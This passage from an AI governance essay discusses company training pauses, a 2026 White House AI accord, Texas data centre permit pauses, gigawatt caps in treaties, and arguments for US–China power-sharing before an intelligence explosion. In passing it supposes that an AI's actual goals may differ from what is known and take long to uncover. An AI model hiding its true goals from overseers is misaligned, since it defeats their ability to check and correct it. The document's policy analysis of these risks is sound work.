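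Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer. These examples show that companies can stop quickly, even at considerable cost, and that a short pause can be productive when engineers know what to look for. But OpenAI stopped after specific incidents and decided for itself when to resume. A software slowdown might involve no incident, and finding out an AI's actual goals could take far longer than repairing a network.

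#### The White House accord

Public calls for a slower pace included an open letter in July, *Pacing the Frontier*, and an essay in September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and international cooperation.

The US government chose self-regulation. On 29 September, six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). They promised internal controls on their models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the results. None of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement, although President Trump called it "morally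 binding". The Federal Trade Commission has also opened an investigation under existing law. The investigation is likely to have more force than the accord because the commission can compel testimony and documents.

The companies met administration officials on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They agreed to hire auditors by the end of December and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027. They also aim to hold their first board committee meetings by the end of January. These steps would take three to four months from the signing, even though the companies volunteered and did not need a new law. The same delay would use up about one-sixth of a 24-month window, or all of a three-month one.

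#### The Texas data centres

Texas restricted the hardware itself, though for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI. Residents worried about electricity, water and pollution, and on 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres waiting for a grid connection. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that the grid operator, ERCOT, paused approvals the same day. In September, Abbott stopped environmental permits until the audit was complete.

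Campaigners found that some data centres were still getting construction permits during the permit pause, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The state environmental agency suspended those permits, then shut down its electronic filing system and made companies apply on paper. It began issuing permits again on 16 November, more than three weeks before ERCOT's full findings were due.

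By then, Abbott had lost his re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep data centres on hold until lawmakers tightened the rules. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that SpaceX received a permit for a $24 billion data centre before she could take office. But a permit does not provide a grid connection, and as of 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had ended its own pause.

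The Texas figures also show how hard it would be to set a limit in gigawatts. Companies had asked to connect more than 474 gigawatts, about five times the state grid's record demand. In September, ERCOT put only 66 gigawatts in its top category and excluded 302 from its first group study. If a treaty counted planned data centres, countries could offer to cancel projects that nobody was going to build. Inspectors would do better to count sites already running or under construction.

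### Commitments made before the burst

In Forethought's paper "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that some opportunities close before very capable AI can help people take them. They accept that many problems can wait, because AI will soon solve them better than people can. But rules that governments adopt early can last a long time. The last major agreement on outer space has stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and the rules governments are now writing for autonomous weapons could influence how many drones they build later.

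New treaties and institutions also take years to negotiate, and AI might not speed this up much. Political leaders and chief executives usually stay in their jobs for years, so the people in charge when a burst begins may still be in charge when the window closes. Choosing responsible leaders beforehand could therefore matter as much as anything they learn during the window.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's strongest argument is that countries have a reason to share power while they are uncertain who will win. They point out that most countries would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. The United States and China could both benefit from agreeing to share before anyone has superintelligent AI, but afterwards the winner would no longer have this reason to agree.

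Suppose each country values resources by their square root, so four times the resources are worth only twice as much. A country with a 50% chance of winning everything should accept any guaranteed share above 25%. Two equal rivals could therefore agree to any split that gives each more than 25%. If a software burst raised one country's chance to 90%, that country would want at least 81%.

The second window might restore some of the uncertainty, because the leader in software could still lose the industrial race. If its chance of winning fell to 60%, it would again accept a share as small as 36%. The countries that supply its chips would also have a way to hold it to a promise. But the leader could use its lead of some months to find other suppliers or take what it needed.

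Enforcing an agreement made before the burst would be much easier during the pause than negotiating a new one. If export laws, chip records and inspection rights already existed, governments could begin using them within weeks of recognising the slowdown. If they started writing the rules only then, a 24-month pause might end before they finished.
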